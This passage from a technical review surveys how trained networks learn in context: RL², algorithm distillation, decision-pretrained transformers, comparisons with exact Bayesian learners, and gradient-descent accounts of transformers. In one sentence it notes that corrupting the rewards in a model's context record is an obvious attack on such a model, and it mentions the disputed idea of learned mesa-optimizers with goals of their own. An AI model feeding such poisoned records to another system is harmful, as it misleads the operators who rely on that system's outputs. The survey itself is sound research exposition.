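Duan and colleagues tested the same idea on larger bandits, with up to 50 arms and 500 pulls. Their network, RL², had 256 recurrent units. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits whose payoff probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. UCB1 is a common version of UCB, and its bonus was tuned separately for each setting.

| Pulls | Arms | RL² | Gittins index | UCB1 | Thompson sampling | Random |
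|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 49.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 64.5 | 49.8 |
| 500 | 5 | 401.6 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 249.8 |
| 500 | 50 | 438.9 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 249.6 |

RL² did best on bandit tasks with few pulls, where it sometimes scored slightly higher than the Gittins index. The index assumes unlimited pulls, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL²'s total reward was 25 points lower than the index's.

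Duan and colleagues found the cause of that gap by training the same network to imitate recorded play by the Gittins method. The imitator matched the method on new bandits, so some setting of the weights does produce near-optimal play, as the theory's realizability condition requires. Trial-and-error training had failed to find such a setting, so the convergence condition did not hold.

The pattern was similar in small random worlds with ten states and five actions, where the network had to learn both the payoffs and where each action led. RL² earned more than the best hand-designed method with 10 tries at a world (156.2 against 150.2), but less than the best hand-designed one with 100 tries (1,913.7 against 1,973.9).

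RL² also had to find a target in mazes using camera images. It had two attempts at each maze and kept its memory between them. In small mazes its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. In mazes larger than any in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. Training included only two attempts per maze. When the agent was given more, its routes got no shorter, and in the large mazes they lengthened again to between 162 and 169 steps. Occasionally the agent found the target on the first attempt but searched for it again on the second. These numbers come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

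### Learning by imitation

The success of the Gittins imitator suggested that training on recordings, without trial and error, could also produce an in-context learner. Imitation can go badly wrong when the expert knows something the imitator doesn't, as with the boxes and the frog. The Gittins player avoided this problem because it based its choices only on the pulls and payoffs that the imitator also saw.

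For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved its whole learning history, from the first clumsy attempts to the last competent ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in a history from the observations, actions and rewards before it. Since the actions get better over time, a model that predicts them well has to reproduce the improvement.

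One of the test tasks, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent sees only its own coordinates and gets a reward at the goal. The frozen transformer started with an empty context, explored, and then returned to the goal on later attempts. A harder version with an invisible key and an invisible door had 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which had appeared in training. The transformer came close to the best possible score on this version. On the Dark tasks, it matched RL² trained for a billion steps.

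Two comparisons support the explanation. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to learn, so having a record of improvement in the training data matters. Context length mattered too. The first signs of learning appeared when the context held about one full attempt, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four attempts.

The transformer also learned new tasks from less experience than the algorithm it imitated, because it reproduced saved histories in which the algorithm's learning looked faster than it was. In the Dark tasks, the original algorithm ran 100 copies at once and pooled their experience, so each history showed the experience of one copy but improvement that drew on all 100. With a source that ran only one copy, Laskin and colleagues made the learning look faster by keeping every tenth attempt and dropping the rest, and the transformer again learned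 faster than its source.

A bandit experiment showed how the training method affects behaviour when the task distribution changes. The rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. RL² did well on bandits like those in training and poorly after the reversal. The transformer, which had been trained to imitate UCB, did nearly as well as UCB itself. The theory explains both results. Maximizing reward in training favours a learner that tries the odd arms first, and this prior helped RL² until the rewards moved. UCB has no such preference. It makes the same choice for a given history in every task, so a good imitation of it doesn't depend on how common each task was in training.

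Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, removed the teacher's learning process. Their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) learns to predict a bandit's best arm from a record of pulls, often haphazard, and their payoffs. The best arm is known during training because the training program generates the bandit. In use, the model starts with an empty record, samples an arm from its predicted probabilities, adds the result to the record, and repeats.

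On bandits with five arms, the DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling, although nothing in its training rewarded exploration. It explores because it is uncertain. When its record is empty, its prediction is spread over all five arms, so sampling actions from that prediction leads it to try them all. Lee and colleagues proved that a model that fits its training distribution exactly is equivalent to posterior sampling, which on bandits is called Thompson sampling. The proof requires that the actions in the record come from a player without access to the hidden task. If the player had that access, a model conditioning on its own past actions would risk the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

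The DPT could also outperform the player that produced its records. In one experiment the arms shared hidden features, so pulling one arm gave information about others. The records came from a Thompson sampler that ignored this shared structure. The trained model clearly beat that sampler and came close to LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features as input. Because the label is always the best arm, the model can learn any regularity that helps predict the best arm, including one that the player in the records never used.

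In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues gave the DPT records of random wandering with an average total reward of 1.1. With such a record in its context, the DPT averaged 61.5 on goals it had never trained on. The method calls for the right answer for every training task, but labels from an ordinary reinforcement learning agent worked about as well. The model learns about a new task only from the record, so corrupting the rewards in it is an obvious attack, which a later section covers.

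### What newer work confirms and revises

The basic effect held up in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026), which again trained transformers on the histories of UCB players. All the models reproduced UCB well on ordinary bandits. The researchers then interrupted each test after 50 pulls with a stretch of random actions that earned no reward, followed by 50 more pulls on the same bandit. A transformer with a short context lost the early pulls and had to explore again. One with a long context handled the 50-step interruption it had trained on but did much worse at 100 and 200 steps. A third design, which repeatedly compresses old experience into a small fixed memory, matched UCB at both longer lengths.

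The bandit did not change during the interruption, so remembering was always the right strategy. If the arms had swapped, the forgetful model might have recovered first. The same limitation applies to most results for both transformer methods, because their test tasks stay fixed while the agent learns. For this reason, Run and Ding ask researchers to report how quickly an agent recovers after a shift and how much outdated evidence misleads it. The restless bandit of 2016 tested adaptation to a changing task, which the better-known transformer results did not.

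The claim that the DPT performs posterior sampling needs more revision. Two theoretical results had supported it: the proof by Lee and colleagues, and *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023). The latter proved that transformers can implement Thompson sampling and LinUCB, and that training on recordings finds such algorithms given enough suitable data. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained models meet two conditions that any posterior sampler must satisfy.

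One condition is that the order of the evidence should not affect the model's choices, because only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm matter in a bandit with fixed payoffs. Chen and colleagues took 5,000 records, sorted each one from the lowest reward to the highest, and compared the model's choice probabilities before and after. They also replaced individual rewards in a way meant to preserve the totals. The DPT failed all 56 tests: its probabilities shifted systematically when they should have stayed the same.

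The other condition is that a consistent forecaster must expect its forecast to stay the same on average. If a player gives an arm a 60% chance of being the best, its average estimate after further imagined pulls must still be 60%. The DPT doesn't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. One variant failed every test of this kind. The other failed nearly all of them, even though its regret on some bandits was about the same as Thompson sampling's.

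These failures are not equally serious. A learner that allows for drifting payoffs should care about order, because recent results tell it more. It would fail the sorting test but could still be a good Bayesian for bandits whose payoffs drift. The second condition holds whatever the learner assumes, but the variant that failed every test had learned to predict the payoff of the best arm. Its imagined pulls are therefore too favourable, and even exact inference would fail the test using them. In the earlier example, one arm always pays 0.6 and an unknown arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. An exact Bayesian gives the unknown arm a 50% chance of being the better one, but if that arm is imagined only when it is the better one, the average estimate after one imagined pull is 75%.

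The other variant learned to predict ordinary pulls from records of Thompson sampling, so its failures are stronger evidence against exact posterior sampling. But 5,000 repetitions can detect even a small bias, so the failures don't show how much the deviation matters. Judging by the regret figures, it often does little harm.

### What behaviour can tell about the procedure inside

Behavioural experiments can show that a frozen network learns and what it learns from, as Wang and colleagues did by withholding the reward. Such experiments can also rule out algorithms the network might be using, as Chen and colleagues did with exact posterior sampling. They don't require access to the weights, which matters to anyone who buys a model as a finished service.

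Identifying the procedure that remains is harder, because different procedures can make the same choices. The two-step task is one example, and the fitted learning rates are another. A player that computes the probability of a recent switch, like the forecaster for the two coins, has no learning rate. Yet fitting the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices will still give a higher rate if the player expects frequent switches. The network's choices did not quite match the rule's predictions, since the fit improved when the fitted model allowed for occasional choices unrelated to the estimated values.

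More behavioural tests can rule out some explanations, but only using the histories that the tester thinks of trying. To learn more, researchers have to examine the network's activations and change them. The 2018 study began to do this. It identified the two units that followed volatility most closely and lowered their output by a fixed amount from the start of a volatile period, and the network's fitted learning rate dropped. This links a particular signal inside the network to the speed of its learning, which couldn't have been shown from its choices alone. Regret curves also can't settle whether such networks are optimizers with goals of their own, because that dispute is partly about what is represented inside them.

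## Comparisons with known optimal algorithms

Researchers can rarely identify a network's learning procedure from its choices alone. But for some simple tasks, statisticians have worked out exactly what the best possible learner must remember, how each observation changes that memory, and what the learner should predict or do next. Researchers can train a network on such a task and compare both its outputs and its memory with the exact solution.

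### Fourteen tasks with exact solutions

Mikulik and colleagues used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with episodes of 20 steps. In the prediction tasks, the network predicted coin flips, draws from three categories, or numbers from a normal or exponential distribution. Each episode of these tasks had a new hidden parameter. The exact learner for the prediction and bandit tasks needs to store only a few numbers, such as the counts of heads and tails or each arm's wins and losses.

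For every task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten LSTM networks from different random starting weights. They compared the networks' forecasts with those of the exact solution by KL divergence, summed over the episode. A bandit can have several equally good choices, so for bandits they compared average rewards instead. The standard for bandits was the Gittins index, which only approximates the best play over 20 pulls. On both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the solutions they were compared with. In the illustrated examples, the networks stayed close to those solutions for 30 steps, although training episodes had only 20.

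The ten networks behaved differently from one another early in training, then converged on the behaviour of the exact solution, as the theory predicts if training finds the minimum of the loss. However, convergence on a problem as small as two arms and 20 pulls does not guarantee convergence on larger tasks. RL² had fallen well short of the Gittins index with 50 arms and 500 pulls.

Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a network given only a fixed window of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly, as the theory predicts. A window as long as the episode almost restored performance on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off.

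### Comparing memories

Mikulik and colleagues used a test from theoretical computer science to compare the networks' internal workings with those of the exact solutions. The test treats each learner as a state machine, in which every input moves the machine to a new state and produces an output. The exact coin forecaster's state is a pair of counts, while the LSTM's state is a list of 64 activations.

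One machine simulates another if a fixed translation exists between their states. Suppose one program counts heads and tails and a second counts heads and total flips. The translation turns (heads, tails) into (heads, heads + tails). After any sequence of flips, it converts the first program's state into the second's, and both programs make the same forecast, so they do the same computation.

The states of a neural network are continuous, so an exact match is too much to ask. The approximate version of the test works like this:

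1. Run both learners on the same inputs. For bandits, the trained network chooses the pulls, and the exact player receives the same pulls and payoffs.
2. Compress the network's state to as many numbers as the exact learner needs, which is two to four. Principal component analysis does this by keeping the directions in which the states vary most.
3. Fit a translator. A separate small network learns from 500 episodes to turn the compressed states into the exact learner's states at the same moments, and 500 new episodes test it.
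4. Measure the state error, the average squared difference between the translated states and the exact learner's real ones.
5. Measure the output error. Put the translated state into the exact learner, read off its output, and compare this with the network's own output.
6. Repeat the procedure in the other direction, translating the exact learner's states into the network's.

Both errors were small in the direction from the network to the exact learner, so the exact learner can simulate the network. In the other direction, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably.

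Mikulik and colleagues think the networks store more than they need. The exact forecaster is in the same state (two heads, one tail) after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in two different states. A translator that receives only "two heads, one tail" can't determine which of the two to produce. Training doesn't penalise a network for also storing the order, provided its forecasts are right. Part of the error may also come from the test, because the researchers put a translated state into the network by setting the main directions and filling in all the others with their averages, which may produce a state the network never reaches by itself.

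Even untrained networks can do well on state error, and on bandits they often scored about as well as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to send every history of inputs to its own distinct state. A flexible translator can then learn to do the counting itself from those states. A small state error therefore shows only that the memory contains the information. Showing that the network's own output uses this information as the exact learner would also requires a small output error, which untrained networks don't achieve. The compression step doesn't distinguish trained from untrained networks either, since the few retained numbers captured 88% to 97% of the variation in trained networks and 93% to 98% in untrained ones.

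The method does not require either learner to be optimal, so it could also compare two trained networks on a task that nobody can solve exactly. The difficulty would be generating inputs that cover enough of what the networks might encounter.

### Hidden change points

These experiments reset the networks' memory at the start of each new task, so the networks never had to work out when the rule had changed. Genewein and colleagues removed this cue by using binary streams of 256 symbols whose bias changes abruptly and without warning.

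The exact algorithms for such streams build on the KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, which forecasts a single coin of unknown bias. Its probability for a one is

(ones so far + ½) / (symbols so far + 1)

After eight ones in ten symbols, the KT estimator gives a probability of 0.77 that the next symbol is a one. The coin program in the first section would give 0.75, because it weights all biases equally, whereas the KT estimator gives extreme biases somewhat more weight. The KT estimator never discards old evidence. Genewein and colleagues therefore added an "oracle" version that receives each change point as it occurs and resets its counts. It serves as a reference for how low the regret could go if change points were visible.

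Without an oracle, a forecaster has to consider all the places where a change might have occurred, and a stream of 256 symbols can be cut into segments in 2²⁵⁵ ways. Partition tree weighting (PTW) makes this manageable by restricting where changes can fall. With probability ½, the bias stays the same throughout. Otherwise it changes exactly halfway, and the same rule then applies to each half, each quarter and so on. The probability of a stretch of data x is then

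PTW(x) = ½ KT(x) + ½ PTW(first half) × PTW(second half)

where KT(x) is the probability that the KT estimator gives to the whole stretch. A single symbol can't be divided, so there PTW and KT agree.

The stream 1100 has probability 0.023 if the bias never changes. The PTW formula gives 0.3125 for each half, 11 and 00, so the total probability is ½ × 0.023 + ½ × 0.3125² = 0.061, of which the change in the middle contributes 0.049. After these four symbols, the probability of a change halfway has risen from 0.5 to about 0.81. PTW considers only five of the eight ways to divide four symbols into segments, and leaves out, for example, a single change after the first symbol. LIN, a slower method, averages over all the ways, with different assumptions about where changes tend to fall.

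Genewein and colleagues trained five kinds of network from ten random starts each: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, versions of both with an extra memory stack, and a transformer. They then measured regret on 10,000 new streams. On streams generated by PTW's assumptions, the best run of each kind came close to PTW, with the plain recurrent network slightly behind. Typical runs varied more, so some designs trained less reliably than others. On streams generated by LIN's assumptions, every run of every network matched LIN almost exactly. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned the interval and did as well as the oracle.

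This comparison measures regret, not memory states, so it doesn't show that the networks compute what PTW computes. But the LSTM matched PTW on PTW's streams, where PTW predicts better than LIN, which is also a strong forecaster. So training apparently taught the LSTM where changes tend to occur, as well as to be ready for them in general.

Genewein and colleagues next tested the networks on sequences with segment lengths drawn uniformly between 1 and 256, so that changes no longer tended to fall at halves and quarters of the sequence. Networks trained on LIN's streams did about as well as LIN itself. Networks trained on PTW's streams did slightly better than PTW, and those that had matched it most closely in training seemed to be the least robust. One plausible reason is that a network that only roughly copies PTW depends less on where changes fall, so its predictions suffer less when they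 fall elsewhere. The effect was small and comes from one pair of distributions. Still, choosing the network with the lowest training loss may mean choosing the one most closely fitted to a pattern that won't last.

Networks trained on sequences of 256 symbols were also tested on sequences of up to 4,096. Their regret relative to PTW grew with length, but their forecasts did not break down, and the LSTMs with and without a stack degraded least. One possible cause of the decline is that a recurrent network must maintain its memory for longer than it did in training. Another is that the pattern of changes shifts with length, because PTW places changes at fractions of the total length. In a further experiment, networks trained on sequences of 32 symbols did worse at other lengths than networks trained at each of those lengths, as one would expect from such a shift.

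Few statistical models have exact solutions like these. The standard for the rest is a slower approximation, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the possible explanations of a data set by a long random walk. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to sample from the full range of plausible parameter values for several common models. On real data sets, the samples were similar in quality to those from the standard methods.

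### Gradual drift

Many rules change little by little rather than in jumps. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied a simple case in which each example pairs an input x with an answer y, and the weights w that connect them drift:

yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ, with wᵢ = γwᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is random noise and γ is the fraction of the old rule kept at each step. With γ = 0.95, about 60% of the original rule remains after ten steps.

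They compared two simplified forms of attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on its context. Attention describes each past example by a key k, which encodes the input, and a value v, which encodes the answer. Linear attention adds up the products of values and keys in a table S and multiplies it by a query q that encodes the current input. Gated linear attention shrinks the table before each addition:

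Sᵢ = λSᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ

With λ = 1 this is ordinary linear attention, which weights examples equally regardless of age. With λ = 0.9, an example from ten steps back has 35% of the weight of a new one, and one from fifty steps back has 0.5%.

For a single gated layer, Qin and colleagues proved that an idealised form of gradient descent finds the best weights from a suitable starting point, and derived the remaining error. In two simplified cases, the error is lowest when λ equals γ, so that the memory fades at the same rate as the rule. In general, the best λ also depends on the noise and the inputs. Their experiments, with ten-dimensional inputs and prompts of 100 examples, confirmed that λ has to suit the drift.

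Qin and colleagues describe the gate as a learnable preference for recent data, but λ is a constant in their theory, and in the experiments they tried several values and marked the best. Their results show that preferring recent data lowers the error, and how strong the preference should be. They don't show that training would find it. Other versions of gated attention compute a separate gate for each input, and training can adjust how those gates are computed.

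The comparison with established methods is also incomplete. Least mean squares and recursive least squares are standard engineering methods for tracking a drifting rule. With γ = 0.95, their errors were 1.01 and 0.89, and the gated layer's error was lower. But the researchers tuned λ, while each standard method had one fixed setting for all speeds of drift. The researchers also left out the Kalman filter, which is exactly optimal for this kind of drift, so the gap to the best possible forecast is unknown.

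Adding layers lowered the error further. Qin and colleagues suggest that different layers follow the drift at different speeds, though they have no proof. They also replaced the attention in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that gating improved its in-context classification of sentences as positive or negative. But the examples in such a prompt all follow the same rule, so the improvement may not come from adapting to drift.

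### Belief states in recurrent agents

*What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) proposes an account of what agents like RL² keep in memory. It treats the training tasks as one environment in which the agent can't directly observe which task it currently faces. The best agent in such an environment keeps a belief state, a probability for each possible task, and updates it by Bayes' rule. On this account, the network's hidden state is the belief state, and its output layer is a policy that acts on it.

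Alver and Precup tested the idea with a control agent called RL¹, which lost its memory after every attempt but whose observations included the current task's identity from the second attempt on. They reasoned that if RL² performed the same as RL¹, RL²'s memory must carry information about the task's identity between attempts.

The bandit experiment had only two tasks. In one, the left arm always gave a reward of 1 and the right arm gave nothing, and in the other the rewards were swapped. Over ten pulls, both agents averaged 9.5, the expected score of a player who guesses on the first pull and chooses correctly from then on. In the second experiment, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it on the first attempt and went straight to it on the second, with an average of 15.5 steps.

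These results are consistent with the belief-state account, but they don't rule out others. A single pull reveals everything about such a bandit, so an agent that stores only the last result and repeats whichever arm gave a reward would also score 9.5. The simulation test is more demanding because it tracks the memory while the evidence is still incomplete.

The account does explain some failures. Other researchers had trained RL² to make a simulated ant robot walk forwards and found that it couldn't then learn to walk backwards. Alver and Precup attribute this to walking backwards not being among the tasks to which the agent can assign a probability. The agent also does poorly where rewards are rare, because it gets little evidence about which task it faces. Alver and Precup also explain why Wang and colleagues' agent seemed to plan in the two-step task. An agent needs some model of what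 its actions lead to in order to update its beliefs correctly. All these explanations came after the results, so they support the account less than successful predictions would.

The belief-state account describes the agent as working out which familiar task it is in. With only two tasks, this description is fair, and more modest than saying the agent has learned a learning algorithm. But when a task can be any coin bias between 0 and 1, updating a belief over tasks is what statisticians mean by learning the bias.

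### Gradient descent inside a transformer

For transformers, much of the debate has focused on linear regression. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained a transformer on prompts made of inputs x, each a list of 20 numbers, and answers y = w · x, with a new hidden w for every prompt. The standard solution is least squares, which picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors. After 20 examples, least squares makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

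Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, argue that transformers learn in context by performing gradient descent in their activations. An earlier paper, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2023), argued this for networks trained directly on regression. The later paper extends the argument to networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

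The argument is easiest to follow when x is a single number. Start with w = 0 and the loss ½ Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)². One step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the forecast for a new input x is

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x)

Linear attention multiplies the current input by each earlier input and adds up the earlier answers in proportion to the results. With suitable weights, one layer performs one step of gradient descent on a small model that exists only in the activations.

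One gradient step is usually not enough to reach the least-squares answer. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) both follow the rule y = 2x. Their Σ xᵢyᵢ is 10, so a step size of 1/5 gives w = 2, the correct answer. The examples (1, 2) and (1, 2) follow the same rule, but their sum is only 4, so the same step size gives w = 0.8. Least squares avoids this by dividing by Σ xᵢ², which is 5 in the first case and 2 in the second. When the inputs are vectors, the division becomes a matrix inversion. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a stack of attention layers can gradually approximate this inversion, a correction called preconditioning, after which a single gradient step lands close to the least-squares answer.

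In each training sequence, a hidden matrix W turned each item into the next, plus some noise. Every sequence had a new W, so memorizing one would not help. After training, the weights of a single linear attention layer almost exactly matched the construction, and the layer's loss matched that of one gradient step. Theory supports this result too. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Ahn and colleagues showed that the best such layer for regression performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent.

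Evidence for deeper networks is less direct. In a standard transformer with seven attention layers, the first layer joined each item to the one before it, which turned the sequence into a set of examples for regression. Standard attention passes its similarity scores through a softmax function, which exaggerates the differences between them, but the researchers could replace a layer after the first with linear attention with little loss in performance, provided that the items had enough dimensions. The error of a network with k layers also fell with context length almost exactly as the error of k steps of the theoretical algorithm did. This agreement is more impressive because they had tuned the algorithm's settings for its own best performance rather than to fit the network.

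Von Oswald and colleagues also trained linear decoders on the activations. These could recover the next item and the preconditioned inputs, and did so more accurately in later layers. As the untrained LSTMs showed, finding a quantity in a network's memory doesn't prove that the network uses it. That objection is weaker here, because a linear decoder can compute less on its own than the translators in the simulation test.

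More telling evidence comes from a mistake that least squares reproduces. When these networks, trained on sequences, received a regression task as a list x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, their error rose briefly before it fell. The first layer pairs every item with its successor, so it also pairs y₁ with x₂, which are unrelated. Least squares applied to the same faulty pairs shows the same brief rise in error.

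A rival explanation of in-context learning is the induction head, a circuit that finds similar earlier items and predicts whatever followed them. It uses the same first layer but does no regression. Its error grows quickly with the dimension of the items, while the error of least squares hardly changes. The networks behaved like least squares on these tasks.

The regression loss in this account weights every past example equally, which suits sequences whose rule stays fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a network could learn a second regression task placed after a first one in the same context, though it had never trained on such a switch. They didn't test frequent hidden changes like those in the binary streams, where good forecasts depend on discounting old evidence. They describe their networks as a "toy model" of a mesa-optimizer, their name for the learned procedure and a disputed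 term that a later section discusses.

### Failures outside the training data

A general algorithm such as least squares works on any regression problem. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested whether a trained transformer implements such an algorithm. They trained it on 20-dimensional inputs that all lay in the same 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from outside that subspace. Least squares still predicted accurately on these inputs, but the transformer did not. The result was very similar when they restricted the hidden weights w instead of the inputs. Even on data from the training distribution, the transformer's error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

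If every w in training lies in one subspace, a Bayes-optimal learner gives zero probability to any w outside it, so it would fail on those too. The network's failure there is evidence that it does not implement least squares, but it agrees with the theory of meta-training. If only the inputs are restricted, an exact Bayesian learner would still handle new ones, because its way of inferring w works for any input. The network was not trained on such inputs, so training did not determine how it would behave on them. In this case it learned something that works on familiar inputs rather than the general procedure.

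Hill and colleagues also found that prompts like those in training produced activations with the same two main directions of variation, while unfamiliar prompts did not. A measure of this pattern was highly correlated with low error. In principle, an operator could use such a measure as a warning that a prompt is unlike those in training.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) tested how precisely transformers solve least squares problems. If each layer performed a step of gradient descent, adding layers should keep reducing the error. In noise-free problems with five unknowns, the squared error of transformers with up to 64 layers stopped falling at about 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent reaches almost a million times better precision. That gap hardly matters for forecasts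 from noisy data, but it is evidence against the claim that the layers carry out standard gradient descent.

The second test matters more in practice. It made the unknowns ten times larger, which scaled the answers in the prompt by the same factor. For gradient descent starting from zero, this multiplies every error by ten and the squared error by 100, but the transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸.

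The architecture is part of the cause. Liu and colleagues proved that a single layer of softmax attention with one head can't exactly multiply two numbers, an operation gradient descent requires, while linear attention can. With a special training recipe, they taught small networks of this kind to carry out steps of gradient descent, and applying the networks repeatedly reduced the squared error to about 10⁻¹³. Because they trained the networks on the steps themselves, the result shows that suitable networks can learn gradient descent, but not that they learn it when trained only on the final answers.

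Later papers extend the account and add alternatives to it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, a version that uses similarities between examples. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer that reaches the least-squares answer without gradient steps by using layer normalization, a standard component that divides activations by their spread. Some small networks trained to output the least-squares estimate mainly used this method, though another mechanism also contributed to the fit. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction that computes the answer directly with masked linear attention, in which each position can use only what came before it.

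Gradient descent and Bayesian inference are compatible explanations. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior on w, the Bayes-optimal forecast is the least-squares forecast with a penalty on large weights, and gradient descent is one way to compute it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) relays a hypothesis that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent, and that larger ones come closer because they can take more steps. The plateau that Liu and colleagues found limits this improvement for standard transformers. Several procedures give nearly the same forecasts on familiar data, so they are easiest to tell apart on unfamiliar data, where the trained networks often behave like none of the textbook algorithms.

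## Experiments that vary the diversity of training tasks

A network trained on many tasks may work out a new task from its data, match it to a task from training, or respond the same way whatever the task is. The first two can be hard to tell apart on familiar tasks. In theory, matching even seems preferable, because when training draws on a fixed pool of tasks, the best predictor is the mixture over those tasks, which gives no probability to any other. A network that handles new tasks must therefore fall short of that optimum, and experiments have shown when this happens.

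### When learning does not pay

A fixed response can be the best strategy even when tasks differ. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) showed this with a two-armed bandit. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other arm's mean reward is drawn anew for each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, and individual rewards vary around that mean with standard deviation σₗ. σₚ measures how much the tasks vary, and σₗ measures how hard each one is to learn. The number of pulls, T, is the agent's "lifetime".

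Each trial of the risky arm loses 1 on average, and the player can recover this loss only in the remaining pulls. Suppose σₗ is zero, so one pull reveals the arm's payoff. With σₚ = 1, the risky arm is better in 16% of episodes, and knowing when it is better raises the average payoff by 0.083 per pull. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only if more than 12 pulls remain. With σₚ = 0.5, the risky arm is better in 2.3% of episodes, the gain is 0.00425 per pull, and more than 235 pulls must remain. Noise reduces the benefit of learning further. When the lifetime is too short, the best player always takes the safe arm, even in episodes where the risky arm is better.

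Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTM networks on bandits with many combinations of σₚ and σₗ. As their calculation predicted, some networks explored and then chose the better arm, while others always took the safe one. The boundary between the two behaviors was sharp. They trained 1,000 networks from different random starts close to this boundary, on the side where learning was the better strategy. Some of these explored and others never touched the risky arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike.

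The pattern was similar in a small grid world with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in 5 places and the largest in 11. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the smallest reward every time. Agents trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium one, and those trained with the longest lifetimes searched for the largest. Agents did worse when tested with a different lifetime than they were trained with.

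The tasks in these experiments stayed fixed within an episode. Lange and Sprekeler suspect, but did not test, that in a non-stationary stream, the time over which the environment stays similar has the same role as the lifetime. If they are right, training on a rule that changes too fast for learning to be worthwhile would produce a network that does not adapt to the changes.

### Bursty data and pools of tasks

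Large language models learned in context although nobody had designed their training for it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the data. They trained a transformer on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image that it had to label. Each character normally kept its label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy its label from the context.

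Chan and colleagues measured learning in context with new characters, which they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence. They measured what the model had stored in its weights with familiar characters whose labels did not appear in the context.

A larger share of bursty sequences strengthened learning in context and weakened the storage of labels. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Giving each character several possible labels, but using only one of them throughout a sequence, also helped learning in context, since it made a stored label less reliable. Most networks were good at learning in context or at storage, but not both. The exceptions were networks trained on data in which a few characters were very common and many were rare, as with words in a language. These networks stored the common characters and could still learn new ones from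 context.

Recurrent networks with as many parameters did not learn in context from the same data. The bandit experiments showed that they can when the training tasks require it, so the failure applies to data that also allows memorization.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many training tasks are enough. In their linear regression problems, the hidden rule w was a list of eight numbers, and each prompt held up to 16 noisy examples. Earlier experiments had drawn a new w for every prompt, but they drew a pool of M rules once and used only those in training.

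They compared the transformer with two exact predictors. The first, the memorizing predictor, is the Bayesian mixture over the rules in the pool. The second is ridge regression, a form of penalized least squares that is optimal for the normal distribution from which the pool was drawn. Suppose the pool contains only the rules y = x and y = 3x, and the new data follow y = 2.5x. Given enough examples, the memorizing predictor settles on y = 3x, while ridge regression approaches y = 2.5x.

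The transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor when it was trained on up to about 64 tasks. With more training tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression and did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on more examples from the same pools of tasks. With pools below the threshold (1,024 to 16,384 tasks), the extra data moved the network towards the memorizing predictor and hurt its performance on new tasks. With pools above it (32,768 tasks or more), the extra data moved the network towards ridge regression and improved its performance on new tasks, although the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss.

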